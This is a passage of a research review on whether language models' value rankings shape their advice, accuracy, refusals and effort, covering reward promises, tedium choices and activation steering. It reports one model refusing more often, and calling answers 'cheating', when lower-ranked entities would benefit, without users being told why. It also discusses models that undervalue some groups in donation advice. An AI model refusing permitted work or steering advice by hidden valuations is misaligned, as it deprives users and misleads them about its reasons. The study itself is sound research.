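|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 (not significant) |

The rankings predicted advice almost perfectly. They predicted accuracy in only some models, and the correlation was positive in some of those and negative in others. Model C's correlation was 0.64, but the effect was small. Its accuracy ranged from 88.9% for the lowest-ranked entities to 89.5% for the highest-ranked ones, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. A difference this small can still produce a high correlation because there were so many questions per entity.

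Refusals on the reading test were just as mixed. Of the three models that sometimes refused, Model C did so more often for lower-ranked entities, Model D more often for higher-ranked ones, and Model E showed no significant pattern. When a low-ranked entity would benefit, Model C was also more likely to say that answering would be cheating. Users who received such a refusal could not tell that the beneficiary had affected it.

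Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on longer tasks, in which the models used tools to research questions or solve security puzzles. They compared only each model's five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked entities, and acknowledge that the test could have missed small effects. If the runs were independent and about half succeeded, the margin of error would be roughly 4 percentage points for the research questions and 7 for the puzzles, too large to detect a difference as small as Model C's on BoolQ.

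Each of these comparisons kept the size of the gift fixed, so they test whether the beneficiary matters, not whether a larger benefit produces more effort.

### Whether the models believed the promise

Another LessWrong commenter suspected that the models in the writing competition could tell it was fake. Doubt would weaken a reward, because a model that gives a promise probability *q* of being true should treat a reward of value *v* as if it were worth *qv*. If *q* is the same for every promise, the larger reward is still more attractive, but larger promises may be harder to believe. If a model values saving 1,000 lives three times as much as saving one, but thinks the larger prize is only a third as likely to be real, the two prizes should produce the same effort.

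The researchers gave two reasons to think that doubt does not explain their result. First, harmful outcomes, such as funding for biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, made the texts worse even though the prompts described the same kind of competition. Second, the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion and much more often seemed to take the story at face value, according to two other models that read it.

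Harmful outcomes affected the models' behaviour, which shows that the models noticed what the sponsor would fund, but not that they believed it. Zhou and Ackerman picked outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. That training could make a model reluctant when a prompt mentions biological weapons, real or fictional. The models' written reasoning is better evidence of what they believed, although a model may not write down every doubt.

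A more realistic story might help. One commenter suggested a story about a student who needs to pass a class to begin a career saving giant pandas, but noted that this would change the stakes from the lives of pandas to one person's chance to work on saving them. The researchers replied that it is hard to make a task realistic without hinting at what they want the model to do.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using a consequence the model actually faces, such as the work itself. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and then do the version they picked. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues.

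For tasks matched on output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine that always reasoned before answering. Wang and colleagues argue that awareness of being tested matters less here, because the model has to do the work either way and neither choice is obviously right.

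The amount of work therefore affects what models choose when the consequence is real. It is less clear that they dislike tedium, since a model might choose a shorter list because it expects to make fewer mistakes. Choosing less work is also different from doing work badly.

### Promising the model money

Rewards can also affect what a model chooses without improving its work. Another commenter cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that preferences do drive behavior. Nahum and colleagues asked five models how motivated they were to do various tasks, and the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. Promising $1,000 for success at a task raised its rating and made models more likely to choose it.

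Some models put in more effort or did slightly better with some of the encouraging messages, but there was no consistent improvement. Discouraging messages reliably made the work worse, but one of them told the model that there was no point in trying hard. That is close to an instruction, and may work for the same reason as telling a model to try hard.

The researchers replied to the commenter that their own experiment changed only the outcome and kept the task the same, and that a model's rating of a task may partly predict how well it will do. This is a fair objection to the ratings, but the $1,000 promise, like the researchers' experiment, changed the reward and not the task. Neither study found that a reward reliably improves the work, so they largely agree on that point.

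### Knowledge of what people value

The rankings may only reflect what models have learned about human values. A model that has learned that people would rather save 1,000 lives than one can answer accordingly without writing a better essay when more lives are at stake. The same learning would be enough to produce donation advice that matches the rankings. Slama and colleagues obtained their rankings by asking which entity has the most positive impact on the world, which is almost the same question as where to donate. They think their results probably reflect associations learned in training rather than the pursuit of goals.

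The points games with stated pain and pleasure leave the same question open. Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models may represent in detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate behaviour. A model could have learned this from descriptions of people and used it to play the game, without being motivated in the same way.

Evidence from the models' internal activations complicates this explanation. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had models choose which of two tasks to complete, then looked for a pattern in the activations that predicted the utilities inferred from those choices. In Gemma 3 27B, they strengthened this pattern for one task and weakened it for the other. The model's chance of choosing the first task went from about 1% at one extreme of this adjustment to about 99% at the other.

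The pattern also changed with the character the model was playing. The model normally scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt told it to be evil. Fixed knowledge of what most people value would not explain this reversal, but knowledge of what the current character would want might.

In Gemma, a pattern that tracks the model's preferences also helps cause its choices between tasks. This doesn't show whether the pattern affects how hard the model works. To test that, researchers could strengthen the pattern for the promised outcome in a writing competition and check whether the text improves.

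Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a ranking that looks misaligned is not necessarily a safety concern, because it doesn't motivate the model. The donation results are a reason to be cautious about this conclusion, since a model that undervalues some group of people may write an equally good essay whoever benefits and still advise a user to send the $1,000 elsewhere.
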